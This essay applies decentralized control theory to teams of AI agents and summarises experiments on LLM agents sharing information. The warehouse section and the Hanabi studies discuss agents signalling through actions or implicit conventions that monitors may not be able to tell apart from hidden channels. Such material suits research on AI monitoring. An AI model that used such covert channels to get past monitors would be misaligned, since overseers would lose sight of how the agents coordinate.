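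The two conventions here are mirror images, so they are equally good for an ordinary cost. In general, though, one set may contain much better gains than another. Feng and Lavaei (2020), in *Connectivity Properties of the Set of Stabilizing Static Decentralized Controllers*, prove that the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of states, even when all the states belong to one connected chain. Every choice of stabilising gains is also the unique optimum for some quadratic cost. Without prior knowledge of where to start, a local search might therefore need exponentially many starting points.

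Two techniques can help with this. Feng and Lavaei prove that the stabilising gains form one connected set if the system is heavily damped, meaning that its motion dies out quickly on its own. *Escaping Locally Optimal Decentralized Control Polices via Damping* (2019) applies this to a four-state example with at least five separate sets, where a thousand random starts led to five different local solutions. As artificial damping gradually increased, the inferior solutions disappeared and the search followed a single path. *Aggressive Local Search for Constrained Optimal Control Problems with Many Local Minima* (2019) reports experiments in which random starts and large steps often made a search jump between sets, but this does not guarantee that the search will reach the best one.

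A single controller is easier to train. *No Spurious Local Minima in Full-Order Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Zheng and Tang, 2026) proves that every local minimum of the LQG cost is global if the controller's memory has as many variables as the system's state. A search can still stall at a saddle point, where the cost is flat but not at a minimum, but the paper shows that adding an unused memory variable almost always creates a direction in which the cost falls. The theorem doesn't cover controllers with less memory, and the paper gives examples of such controllers with local minima that aren't global.

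For teams, quadratic invariance makes the search for linear rules convex. Without this or a similar structure, finding the best gains is NP-hard in general. In *Action-Dependent Policies for Multi-Agent Linear Quadratic Regulation*, Liu, Jing and Wang (2026) trained six agents that each saw only some of the others' states. Gradient descent stopped at a cost of 130, compared with 92 for a controller that saw everything. They then added links that let an agent see another's action before choosing its own. The cost fell to 99 with six links and to 92 with 14 of a possible 15.

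Seeing actions helps because a linear agent's action reveals something about what it saw. In a two-agent example from the same paper, training cut the first agent's gain from 0.124 to 0.012, and the second agent learned to multiply the first one's action by about 23. The cost fell from 0.38 to 0.24. This is much like the worker who pushes the crate by a millionth of x₀ so that the operator can multiply the push back up. It has the same weakness, since any error in observing the action is also multiplied by about 23. The gains can keep growing during training, so the gradient method may never converge. Liu and colleagues restore convergence by penalising large multipliers, which leaves the cost slightly above the optimum. Their proof that training finds the global optimum applies only to starting points close to it.

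The gradient method of Nguyen and Malikopoulos for teams with delayed sharing guarantees less. Under the assumed model, its result is never worse than the linear controllers it starts from, but it may still be far from the best linear set. The starting controllers must already be stable. The gradient has an exact formula that amounts to a least-squares fit, measuring how well each agent's private data predict the change in action that would have lowered the current and future cost. The algorithm accepts a step only if the system remains stable and the cost falls, and otherwise shortens the step.

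### Vehicle platoons

Platoons of automated vehicles that follow one another closely are a practical use of linear controllers with separate information. Each vehicle multiplies its errors in position, speed and sometimes acceleration by fixed gains. *Experimentally-Driven Analysis of Stability in Connected Vehicle Platooning* (2025) gives conditions on the gains for two guarantees. *Internal stability* means that the vehicles can hold the target gap and speed. *String stability* means that a disturbance doesn't grow as it passes from vehicle to vehicle. A platoon can be internally stable without being string stable. If each vehicle's error settles but peaks 5% higher than its predecessor's, a one-metre error at the front grows to 2.7 metres after 20 vehicles and 130 metres after 100.

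Neither guarantee means that the gains are optimal, and both can fail if each vehicle knows too little. *A Cooperative Implementation of Mesh Stability in Vehicular Platoons* (2026) cites a result that identical controllers using only onboard measurements to hold the gap don't achieve string stability. Giving the vehicles different controllers can fix this, and it works much better if each vehicle also passes information to its follower.

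Linear guarantees also stop applying when an engine or brake reaches its limit, because the action is then no longer a fixed multiple of the error. *A Nonlinear CTH-Based Adaptive Cruise Controller With Safety and String Stability Guarantees* (2026) starts from a standard linear controller, whose target gap grows with speed, and adds a nonlinear term to keep speeds within bounds. *Safe Platooning under Input Constraints with Link-Wise Velocity String Stability* (Trakas, Bechlioulis and Berger, 2026) presents a nonlinear controller that uses only local distance and speed measurements. It proves that, under stated conditions on the vehicles and their starting positions, the vehicles don't collide, braking and propulsion stay within their limits, and the bounds on speeds and spacing errors don't depend on the platoon's length.

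Nonlinear controllers can have guarantees too, but each one needs its own proof, whereas the eigenvalue test works for any fixed set of linear controllers.

### When the noise is larger than expected

Signalling through marks works only if the operator can tell the marks apart. The next table shows what happens in the standard case if the fog is thicker than the designer assumed and nobody changes the rules. The two-level rule uses marks at ±5, and the operator still estimates as if the noise had a standard deviation of 1.

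| Standard deviation of the noise | Marks at ±5 | Marks every 7 metres | Linear, gain 0.958 | Linear, gain 0.042 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as designed) | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 12 | 8.3 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 16 | 29 | 23 | 1.00 |

The cost of the two-level rule rises steeply because confusing the marks makes the operator miss by 10 metres. With a noise standard deviation of 3, this happens about once in 21 attempts. Telling the operator how thick the fog is would reduce the cost only from 4.9 to 4.0, because the marks are too close together. The 7-metre marks have a lower cost at the noise level they were designed for, but fail sooner as the noise grows.

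The two linear pairs perform equally well under the design assumptions but behave very differently. In the pair with gain 0.958, the operator follows the apparent position, so it copies nearly all of the noise. In the pair with gain 0.042, the worker pushes the crate almost to the centre and the operator mostly ignores the apparent position. Only the second pair is robust to noise, so linearity can't explain the robustness.

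Linear controllers do make costs easy to predict. If s is the standard deviation of the noise, the two linear costs are 0.042 + 0.918s² and 0.958 + 0.0017s², and two measurements at different noise levels are enough to find either formula. The two-level rule's cost is harder to predict. It is only 0.44 at s = 1.5 but 4.9 at s = 3, so an engineer who tested the rule at the lower noise level could easily underestimate its cost at the higher one.

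### When the partner's rule is different

A signalling pair can also fail because one agent uses a different rule from the one its partner expects. For example, the operator expected marks at ±5, but the worker used a linear rule, which resulted in a cost of 9.75.

A smaller mismatch can be just as harmful. Suppose both agents use marks every 7 metres, but the worker measures from a point 3.5 metres to the right of the true centre. Every crate then ends up halfway between two of the operator's marks, so the operator misses by 3.5 metres every time and the cost rises from 0.19 to 12.4.

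With the same error, the cost of the 0.958 linear pair rises by less than 0.001, because the worker hardly moves the crate and the operator goes by what it sees. The cost of the 0.042 pair rises to 11.7, because the worker now gathers the crates around the wrong centre and the operator barely uses what it sees.

Each linear pair therefore withstands only one of the two errors, heavy noise or a disagreement about the centre. A designer needs to know which error is more likely before calling either pair safe.

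### Is simplicity worth the cost?

The argument for keeping linear controllers is strongest when stability matters more than efficiency, when the model is uncertain, or when the possible saving is small. A designer can check a linear team with one matrix calculation and repeat it for each plausible error in the model. In Yüksel and Tatikonda's two-sensor example, the known nonlinear scheme saves less than 3%, which hardly justifies giving up that check.

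In the standard crate problem, the best linear pair has nearly six times the cost of the best known nonlinear pair, and in other cases the ratio exceeds a thousand. Keeping linear rules there sacrifices a lot of performance for predictability, especially since a nonlinear rule can be simple too. "Push the crate to the nearest mark" takes one number to specify, and a designer can calculate its cost at each noise level.

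The designer can also accept a higher cost in exchange for a safety margin. At the noise level the design assumes, marks every 10 metres give a cost of 0.33, compared with 0.19 for marks every 7 metres. If the noise is 50% larger, the cost is 0.42 with the wider spacing and 1.12 with the narrower, while the best pair of linear controllers still has a cost of 0.96.

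## Which assumptions behind AI agent deployments does the result bear on?

A designer can choose and check numbers such as the spacing of marks or the gain of a linear rule. In a team of AI agents, each agent is a large language model in a software loop that lets it plan, use tools and look at the results. Its controller is whatever the model does with the text it receives, which a designer can't set or check as directly. Developers therefore rely on dividing the work sensibly, limiting what each agent can do, and testing.

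### How developers build agent teams

Anthropic's guide *Building multi-agent systems* describes a common design in which a lead agent, or *orchestrator*, splits a task among subagents. Each subagent has its own *context*, the text that a model can draw on when it responds. In one example, a support agent diagnosing a technical fault needs to know about the customer's order. A lookup agent reads more than 2,000 tokens (word fragments) of order history and returns a summary of 50 to 100 tokens, which is all the support agent sees of that history.

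In research teams, subagents similarly search in parallel and return condensed findings. Some teams also have a verifier, which receives the finished work and a list of criteria but not the history behind them.

Developers keep this information apart on purpose. One reason, according to Anthropic, is that a model's answers can get worse as its context fills with irrelevant material. Another is security. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), issued jointly by six agencies from five countries (CISA, 2026), recommends separate roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", each with the fewest permissions it needs.

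*Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's IMDA, a government agency, describes a company, Stability, whose 26 internal agents have access to as much company information as possible. Stability's first agent for outsiders gets a restricted set of data, which the internal agents select.

Such teams were still uncommon in mid-2026. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, consulted companies for the Australian government and found none that deliberately connected different agents across several business functions. Coding tools that start their own worker agents were an exception. In customer service, a router agent might hand a query to a specialist, but it typically passed on the entire original context, and often only one agent was active at a time. This kind of handoff comes close to partial nesting because the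 later agent knows what the earlier one knew, which would not be true if it received only a 100-token summary.

Anthropic reports that several agents consistently beat one when irrelevant context is a problem, when tasks can run in parallel, or when specialised tools and instructions help. In other cases, coordinating several agents usually isn't worth it, and a team typically uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent. In their official guidance, the agencies recommend separate roles mainly to limit damage. Neither Anthropic nor the agencies claim that these designs produce an optimal team, so Witsenhausen's theorem doesn't contradict them. It does bear on four assumptions that a designer could easily make when using the designs.

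### Agents that pass their checks separately

Anyone following official guidance should not assume that agents that are acceptable alone will be acceptable together. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that safe agents do not necessarily form a safe collection. IMDA recommends testing agents both individually and together, since tests of individual agents can't predict everything the group will do. The Australian Cyber Security Centre calls component-level analysis insufficient and suggests running evaluations with and without other agents present.

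Witsenhausen's result refutes the assumption if "acceptable" means close to the best achievable performance. In the standard crate problem, the linear pair passes every test that changes one rule at a time, but its cost is nearly six times the best known.

If "acceptable" means safe, the theorem isn't needed. Two heaters that are each stable alone can be unstable together, even with perfect thermometers.

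A joint test exposes the problem with the heaters quickly, because the temperature error grows while the tester watches. A joint test of the linear pair gives a cost of 0.96, and nothing looks wrong. Neither agent has made a mistake, so the tester can discover that 0.96 is a poor result only by comparing it with another, such as the cost for a pair in which both rules are different.

A multi-agent system can be compared with a single agent that has all the information. Anthropic has seen teams spend months building elaborate multi-agent systems, only to find that better instructions for one agent worked equally well. An ideal controller with all the information would do at least as well as any group of controllers that divide it, but a single AI agent might not, because one model may handle a long context badly. The comparison would still reveal some multi-agent systems that perform poorly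 even though each agent passes its own tests.

### One agent summarises, another acts

A team with a Reader and an Actuator resembles a filter followed by a gain. In a single LQG controller, the filter doesn't depend on the cost function. It would be convenient if a developer could likewise build a summarising agent without knowing how the next agent will use the summary.

Witsenhausen's result suggests caution about an agent that only reads and reports, though a simpler argument is enough to show why. Any short summary leaves something out, and what it can safely leave out depends on the decision that follows. Suppose the lookup agent reports that an order arrived on 3 March but omits that the customer also bought a power adapter for another country. That is a reasonable summary of the order but a bad one for diagnosing why the device won't start.

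The result shows that the assumption doesn't hold in general when an agent also changes what the next agent observes. Suppose one coding agent edits a program, and a second reads the result and decides what to change next. The first has left in an old function that nothing calls. This could mean that the function is obsolete or that the work is unfinished, depending on the convention the first agent follows. The second agent can't tell which without knowing the convention, just as the crane operator can't interpret a reading of 2 without knowing whether the worker rounds up or down.

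Anthropic gives similar advice from experience. It recommends having the agent that writes a feature also write its tests, because it already has the context, and keeping work on a shared state with one agent. In one experiment with a separate planner, implementer, tester and reviewer, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work.

Verifiers are the main exception in Anthropic's guide. A verifier that runs a fixed set of tests doesn't need the reasoning behind the code, so a developer can design it separately. The theorem has no bearing on verifiers' usual failure, which is to report success after only one or two tests have run and passed.

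### Actions that also inform

The third assumption is that an action matters only for its direct effect. The crate problem shows this is false, since a push can be worthwhile just because it makes the crate easier to locate.

An invented warehouse shows how this might look with AI agents. A stock agent knows exactly how many boxes are on a shelf. A booking agent has to reserve van space for exactly that number, but it sees the shelf only through a camera. The error in the camera's count is a whole number from −4 to +4, with all nine values equally likely. The agents can't send each other messages. Each box of error in the booking costs £1, and moving a box between the shelf and the back room costs 10p. The number of boxes varies widely from day to day, and its last digit is equally likely to be any of 0 to 9.

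If the stock agent leaves the shelf alone, the booking agent's best option is to book whatever the camera shows. Its average error is then 20/9 boxes, which costs £2.22.

The stock agent could instead adjust the shelf to the nearest multiple of ten, moving 2.5 boxes on average at a cost of 25p. The camera's count would then always be within four of the right multiple, so the booking agent could round it to the nearest ten and never be wrong. On a day with 43 boxes, the stock agent takes three away. If the camera shows 44, the booking agent correctly books 40, and the total cost is 30p. If neither agent had rounded, the same camera error would have made the booking agent book 47 and lose £4.

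| | Booking agent uses the camera's count | Booking agent rounds it to the nearest ten |
|---|---|---|
| Stock agent leaves the shelf alone | £2.22 | £3.17 |
| Stock agent makes it a multiple of ten | £2.47 | £0.25 |

An observer who knows only the stock agent's task, to keep track of the boxes with as little handling as possible, would find the rounding wasteful. Over a hundred days the agent spends £25 moving about 250 boxes, and nothing in its own records would justify the expense, because it knows the count no better than before.

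If the observer stops the other agent from rounding but the booking agent keeps doing it, the average cost rises from 25p to £3.17, which is more than if neither agent had ever rounded. Even if the booking agent goes back to trusting the camera, the cost is nearly nine times the original 25p.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends systems that flag differences between an agent's stated intentions and its observed behaviour, and IMDA suggests using some agents to watch others for anomalies. Such a monitor could well flag the rounding. The flag would be justified, because an outside observer can't tell a useful signal from a fault or from a hidden channel that the designer never approved. The sensible remedy is to write the convention into both agents' instructions and show it to whoever does the monitoring.

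Witsenhausen's theorem doesn't cover the warehouse, because the warehouse's costs rise in proportion to the error instead of the error squared, and neither the stock nor the camera error is Gaussian. The warehouse has the same trap, though, since changing either agent alone from the top left of the table makes things worse.

### Small changes in input

Testers can't try every input, so they often assume that an agent that handles two similar cases well will handle the cases between them in much the same way. This assumption fails for the stock agent, which leaves 40 boxes on the shelf when there are 44 and 50 when there are 45. Adding one box to a test case has only a one in ten chance of revealing such a jump.

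Witsenhausen's result is a reason for caution about the assumption but doesn't refute it, because a nonlinear rule can be smooth. A smooth rule can still be very steep. When the crane operator aims at 5·tanh(5y), changing the apparent position from −0.1 to 0.1 metres moves the hook by 4.6 metres. Abrupt behaviour is therefore not always a defect, and a designer who insists on gradual responses may exclude the rules that perform best.

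The theorem has no bearing on why language models themselves can be erratic. Reid and colleagues list sensitivity to small changes in a prompt's wording among the models' known weaknesses, and that sensitivity isn't an optimal response to anything.

Small changes to an agent's instructions need the same caution. IMDA warns that small modifications can have larger effects as a system becomes more complex, and recommends a review process for changes. It says minor changes, such as prompt refinements, may go through a lighter review, but whether a change is minor depends on which other agents rely on the behaviour it changes. Suppose someone edits the stock agent's prompt to aim for the nearest number ending in 5 instead of 0. The agent still moves 2.5 boxes on average, so a test of that agent alone would show no loss. But the booking agent now rounds every count to a number that is five boxes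 out, and the average cost rises from 25p to £5.25.

### Where the analogy breaks

The most obvious objection is that language-model agents can usually talk to each other. If the stock agent could send the message "43", the booking agent would book 43, nobody would move a box, and the cost would be zero. As with an exact radio report in the crate problem, a reliable message that is easy to send works better than any arrangement of boxes.

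But agents don't always have such a channel. Reid and colleagues note that assistants working for different people in the same company may interact only through shared documents, calendars or codebases. One assistant edits a calendar and another has to work out what the edit means, which is probably the closest everyday counterpart to the crate.

Messages between agents also have drawbacks and can fail. Anthropic attributes part of the extra token use in agent teams to coordination messages and summaries. IMDA points out that sharing more context makes leaks of sensitive data more likely, so some teams have good reason to limit what each agent knows. An agent may also ignore or misread the messages it receives. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that current agents often fail to share information effectively even when they can exchange messages.

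A second difference is that language-model agents aren't optimal, so a real team may do worse than even the best linear pair. A linear rule is also hard to define for an agent whose inputs and outputs are text. The ratios in the crate problem therefore can't be used to estimate how much a particular AI team is losing.

Language models, unlike ideal agents, can't be relied on to ignore information they don't need, which is why Anthropic recommends separate contexts. Giving every agent the full record removes the obstacle that Witsenhausen identified, but it may make each agent worse at its job. A developer has to measure which effect is larger.

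The costs are rarely quadratic either. Many tasks for AI agents either succeed or fail, and some errors are far worse than their opposites, such as wrongly deleting a database rather than wrongly keeping it. The flag problem has a linear solution even though it has the same information structure as the crate problem, so we can't infer from the information structure alone that an AI team needs signalling.

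Training might make some of the theory apply again. If developers reward a whole team for its final result, they reward any action that helps another agent, including one that looks pointless on its own. When Park and colleagues trained agents with a reward that depended only on the final decision, the way the agents communicated changed. So agents may signal even when no one has told them to.

However, agents may not learn to signal even when signalling is rewarded. If a stock agent tries rounding before the booking agent has adapted, the cost rises from £2.22 to £2.47, and an ordinary learning algorithm would then make the stock agent less likely to round. Park and colleagues also observe that developers still mostly train and test models individually. Such training gives a model little incentive to develop conventions with a partner, though its developer can still supply them in the instructions.

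### What risk analyses say about private information

Published analyses of multi-agent risk discuss differences in what agents know mostly as a source of mistakes. Reid and colleagues' 2025 report lists six ways in which agent teams under a single organisation can fail. One is communication failure, which includes misinterpretation and lost information. Another is "deficient theory of mind", which occurs when an agent makes wrong assumptions about what other agents know, want or will do. IMDA also warns that agents on the same task may interpret the user's intention differently and work towards different goals.

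Wrong assumptions explain only one of the two failures in the warehouse. If the booking agent rounds and the stock agent doesn't, one of them has misjudged the other, and the cost is £3.17. In the other failure, in the top left of the table, the stock agent knows that the booking agent trusts the camera, and the booking agent knows that nobody has adjusted the shelf. They still pay nearly nine times as much as necessary, even though there are no wrong beliefs to correct.

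Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, treat information as one of four basic elements of any agent team, alongside players, strategies and payoffs. They describe messages between language-model agents as signalling and list modelling information structures as future work. Their signals are mainly messages that agents exchange before acting, whereas in Witsenhausen's problem the action itself is the signal. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo from a 2026 workshop, argues more generally that current risk-management frameworks aren't equipped for risks from interactions between agents.

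None of these analyses appears to apply Witsenhausen's theorem. Their warnings draw on experience with AI agents, consultations with companies and general game theory. Park and colleagues come closest to the mathematics, because they define their test problems as team theory does, with one shared payoff and specified limits on what each agent can observe, and they cite Radner's 1962 paper. But they use the framework to measure what language models do, not to derive guarantees about them.

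## What do experiments with AI agents that hold different information show?

Witsenhausen's theorem describes ideal agents, which always do the best their information allows. Real AI agents may keep useful facts to themselves or misuse the facts they receive. Experiments can show whether they pool what they know when they can talk, and whether they develop codes when talking is restricted. None of the experiments so far uses a linear-quadratic problem, so they can't confirm or refute a theorem about linear controllers.

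### Splitting one decision among several agents

Park and colleagues built TeamGym's problems from 12 collections of real material. Six are legal, and the others contain company filings, medical records, biomedical papers and software. For each decision, they looked for a set of *pivotal* facts that together settle it but leave it open if any one is missing. In a tax case, the pivotal facts might include a person's income and whether they are married.

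They gave each problem to the same model in three ways.

- A single agent receives all the pivotal facts and decides.
- Several agents receive one pivotal fact each, and a coordinator questions them one at a time before deciding.
- The agents receive documents that contain their facts and have to find them before they can report them.

Averaged over eight models and the 12 collections, the single agent's success rate was 63.4%. The rate fell by 22.9 points when the facts were spread across a team, and by another 19.9 points when the team had to find them in documents.

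The eight models were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, three sizes of Gemma 3 and two of Qwen3. Their success rates differed widely, as these figures for six of the collections show.

| Problems | Average, one agent | Average, team | GPT-5.5, one agent | GPT-5.5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial contracts | 90% | 73% | 97% | 93% |
| Tax calculations | 64% | 37% | 93% | 91% |
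| Claims about company filings | 59% | 25% | 87% | 87% |
| Medical records | 79% | 45% | 97% | 66% |
| Questions about code | 49% | 35% | 84% | 44% |
| Code repair | 9% | 2% | 72% | 19% |

GPT-5.5 lost almost nothing in the first three rows and a great deal in the last three. So a capable model can pool a few short facts but may not be able to coordinate a long repair. The single-agent figures favour GPT-5.5 somewhat, because Park and colleagues kept only problems it had solved at least once with all the facts.

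Some of the average drop is unrelated to sharing information. In the legal tests, 276 team attempts failed because the software couldn't read an agent's reply in the required format, and the two Claude models accounted for 250 of them. Counting only attempts that produced a valid decision, the first drop in these tests was 20.5 points instead of 25.5. Tight message limits also lowered success rates. For GPT-5.5 on contracts and court cases, raising the limit from 32 to 128 tokens increased the success rate from 55% to 79%, and raising it to 256 brought no further gain.

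In Park and colleagues' experiments, dividing long documents among agents helped on some tasks and hurt on others. On problems about financial regulations, GPT-5.5 succeeded 89% of the time when it read all the documents alone and 56% when a team divided them. On calculations from company filings, the success rate was 73% alone and 90% with a team. The team's advantage on the filings may be partly due to the lone model failing to give a usable answer, which happened in 18 of 60 attempts across the two finance collections.

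### The best way to talk depends on who knows what

Park and colleagues also compared five ways of running the discussion. In three of them, the agents spoke in a fixed order, chose the next speaker themselves or all spoke at once. In the other two, a coordinator questioned one agent at a time or put the same question to everyone.

No arrangement was best for every distribution of facts. In the legal tests, letting each speaker choose who spoke next scored 3.9 points higher than having all agents speak at once when everyone already knew one of the facts, but 9.8 points lower when the team included an extra agent with no pivotal fact. Most such effects were modest across 11 of the collections. Changing who held the facts shifted the comparison with a one-at-a-time coordinator by at most 6.5 points.

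Follow-up experiments identified two of the causes. In finance problems run with Qwen3 models, speaking in a fixed order beat the coordinator by 17.8 points when each agent held one fact, and by 31.4 points when one agent held all but one of the facts. The coordinator nearly always called on the right agents, but it asked narrow questions, and an agent with several facts might report only the one that answered the question. When the researchers replaced each question with "It is your turn to contribute", the fixed order's lead no longer grew when one agent held most of the facts.

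The other cause was irrelevant messages. In tax problems where one agent held nearly all the facts and everyone spoke at once, the team succeeded 21% of the time when the researchers gave documents to the agents without facts. An ideal decision-maker would have ignored those agents' messages, but deleting them before the final decision raised the success rate to 69%.

### Rewarding only the final decision

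Park and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The reward was GPT-5.5's score for the team's final decision, and it did not depend on who spoke or what they asked.

In one experiment, researchers trained a coordinator together with the agents it questioned on contract problems. Their score on 36 validation problems rose from 12.0% to 22.4%. The coordinator went from questioning every agent on 81% of problems to doing so on all of them, and it kept its questions to about 12 words. When the researchers instead trained the other agents first and the coordinator afterwards, the score was similar, at 23.3%, but the coordinator's questions averaged 48 words. Its opening question usually copied the whole problem, and it left out at least one agent in a third of the cases.

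The jointly trained coordinator's behavior carried over to 26 problems about merger agreements, a kind it had not trained on. It questioned everyone in all 26, compared with 20 before training, but the score rose only from 5.1% to 5.6%.

The other experiment had no coordinator. Each speaker either chose the next speaker or ended the discussion and made the decision. Training raised the score on claims about company filings from 21.9% to 41.1%. The researchers also tested the team on 40 new financial calculations with four agents each, after training it on calculations with only two or three. The score rose from 33.5% to 41.1%, and the share of discussions in which everyone spoke rose from 62.5% to 82.5%.

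More discussion was not always more useful. To compare the discussions, the researchers had GPT-5.5 make the final decision using transcripts from before and after training. On the claims, its score rose from 34.1% to 46.7%, and the later transcripts contained more of the pivotal facts. On the new calculations, its score went from 49.6% to 44.8%, a difference that could be chance, and the transcripts showed no clear increase in pivotal facts. The trained team's own score on the new calculations was higher, which may be largely because it reached a final decision more often.

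Each result comes from a single training run. The researchers also used the validation problems for contracts and claims to choose which version of the model to keep, so those scores are probably a little too high. The main changes were in who spoke and what they asked, and Park and colleagues don't report that the agents invented a code.

### Hidden profiles in people and in language models

Psychologists have studied how groups pool information since the 1980s, using a task called a *hidden profile*. The facts everyone knows favour a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by combining facts that individual members hold. According to *Consilience* (2026), a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that these groups spend much more of their discussion on facts everyone knows than on facts only individual members hold, and that they find the right answer less often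 than groups whose members all have the full information.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, turned the task into a benchmark called HiddenBench. In one problem, four agents choose where to evacuate people, and nobody tells them that their information differs. They all know that a city across a bridge and a town beyond a tunnel have supplies or volunteers ready, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to a hill. Only one agent knows that the river is almost up to the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam is about to release water. The remaining two each hold facts that, when combined, suggest the tunnel is blocked. The right choice is the hill, which still has a driveway.

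On three such problems, the researchers tested human groups as well as teams of GPT-4.1 agents.

| | Correct before discussion | Correct after discussion | Correct with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 did better than people when it had all the facts, and worse when it had to get them from others. Discussion closed about 54% of the gap for people and 31% for GPT-4.1. Both tend to settle on what everyone already knows, but three problems are too few to show how much worse language models are in general.

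On the full set of 65 problems, teams averaged 30.1% across 15 models, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. Teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents did best, at 67.1%. The average may depend on how the researchers chose the problems. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65, and the researchers kept only problems that it usually solved with all the facts and rarely solved without them.

The agents mostly failed to bring up their private facts, though they used facts well once they were shared. On 18 of the problems, the researchers automatically added each agent's information to its first message, and GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6%. Instructing agents to share everything worked less well, reaching 46.7% on the three original problems. Extending the discussion from 15 rounds to 20 didn't help. Larger teams did worse, with discussion adding 35 points for three agents and less than one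 for seven.

A simple procedure recovered most of the loss. For two rounds, each agent stated one or two relevant facts and gave a reason the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarised the evidence and voted. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 18 problems from 3.7% to 80.0%, even though nobody had told the agents that they held different facts.

Even ideal agents lose some performance in the crate problem because the worker can't tell the operator where the crate started. In HiddenBench, agents can share this kind of information in a sentence, so ideal agents wouldn't have that loss. Nonlinear rules don't fix the problem when agents could have shared a fact but didn't.

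### Sending an estimate instead of the facts

Even agents that report honestly can choose the wrong thing to report. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes two agents checking whether a delivery matches an order. One knows which of two connectors the customer ordered, and the other knows which one was delivered. If both types are equally likely, each agent's best estimate of the chance of a match is 50%, whatever it has seen. Sharing these estimates therefore gives neither agent new information, but they can settle the question by sharing the connector types.

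In their tests on 60 such order-and-product pairs, which also involved capacity and temperature, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44, while passing on the facts gave it in all 60. But when three agents had independent noisy readings of the same machine, combining their probabilities and correcting for what they all knew gave the exact answer in all 32 cases.

A single LQG controller can safely reduce its readings to a best estimate of the state, but a team member that reduces its evidence to its own best estimate of the answer may discard information its partner needs. This happens even though no member's action changes what the others see, so the failure is simpler than the one in Witsenhausen's problem.

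Asking before answering can also help. Chu and Shen gave one agent a table of 16 or 64 entries and another agent the number of the entry it needed. With messages limited to 64 tokens, teams of Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly when the second agent asked first. They answered 74 correctly when the first agent had to send its message without knowing which entry was needed. Asking first no longer had an advantage when a more compact code let the first agent send the whole table.

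### Hanabi, a game that rations talk

In the card game Hanabi, each player sees everyone's cards except their own. The players share one score and try to build five coloured stacks from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can give a hint only by naming a colour or a number and pointing to all the matching cards in another player's hand, and hints are limited. Good players therefore give their choice of hint an extra meaning, such as "play this card now".

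This is signalling, although hints make it easier than in the crate problem, where the worker can communicate only by pushing.

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that three reinforcement-learning systems, BAD (2019), SAD (2020) and Off-Belief Learning (2021), scored about 24 in two-player Hanabi with copies of themselves but did worse with unfamiliar partners. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) cites a 2020 finding that Hanabi agents which play well together fail with agents that learned separately. The small crate problem has the same difficulty, because the choice between rounding up and rounding down is arbitrary. Agents trained with Other-Play (2020), a method that discourages conventions based on such arbitrary choices, scored higher with human partners than ordinary self-trained agents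 did.

A lower score with a new partner shows that a convention existed but not how much the players relied on it. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) measured this reliance more directly. For each card played, they calculated the exact chance that it would fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. Then they subtracted the actual failure rate. If cards with a calculated failure chance of 5 in 8 fail only 2 times in 8, the partner's choices must have conveyed something beyond the literal hints, provided that the shuffle was fair and nobody peeked.

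| Players | Calculated minus actual failure rate |
|---|---|
| Pairs of rule-based programs | −0.6 points |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | +1.6 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 5 | +21.7 |
| Pairs of people | +26.2 |

Off-Belief Learning trains its first level to take past actions literally, and each later level to interpret them as if the previous level had made them. Judging by the literal hints alone, the cards that level 5 played were about three times as risky as those that level 1 played, yet they failed less often. This is good evidence that trained agents can learn to convey more than the rules of the game let them state. But a partner who prefers to hint at playable cards would also produce a gap between apparent risk and actual failures, so the result doesn't prove that the agents share an agreed code. The people in the sample also had help, because they played on a website whose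 community publishes and teaches its conventions.

Fukushima and Puphal tested how much the level 5 agents depend on these signals by blocking plays in situations where the gap was large. When plays were blocked in one situation at a time, the agents lost little more than when equally frequent plays were blocked at random, because they moved some of their signaling to other situations. When plays were blocked in several situations at once, the agents lost 1.84 points, compared with a total of 0.77 when the same situations were blocked separately. A developer who removed suspected signals one at a time could wrongly conclude that the agents hardly use them.

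### Language models at Hanabi

Ramesh and colleagues tested 17 language models in teams of two to five. The best, including o3 and Grok-3 Mini, averaged about 15 to 18 points. Experienced human players score about 18 to 23, and the best specialised programs more than 23. The models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what newer ones can do.

Some of the shortfall came from poor tracking of what each player could deduce from past hints. The best scores came from prompts that listed these deductions. When four of the strongest models had to keep track of them on their own, their average scores fell by 1.2 to 3.7 points.

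Mixed teams did better than earlier results with trained agents would suggest. Teams of Grok-3 Mini averaged 14.9 and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3, while teams with one Grok-3 Mini among o4-mini players scored in between. A likely explanation is that language models rely mostly on literal hints and familiar strategies, which a new partner can follow. But Ramesh and colleagues tested only one combination of models and didn't measure how much meaning the models' hints carried.

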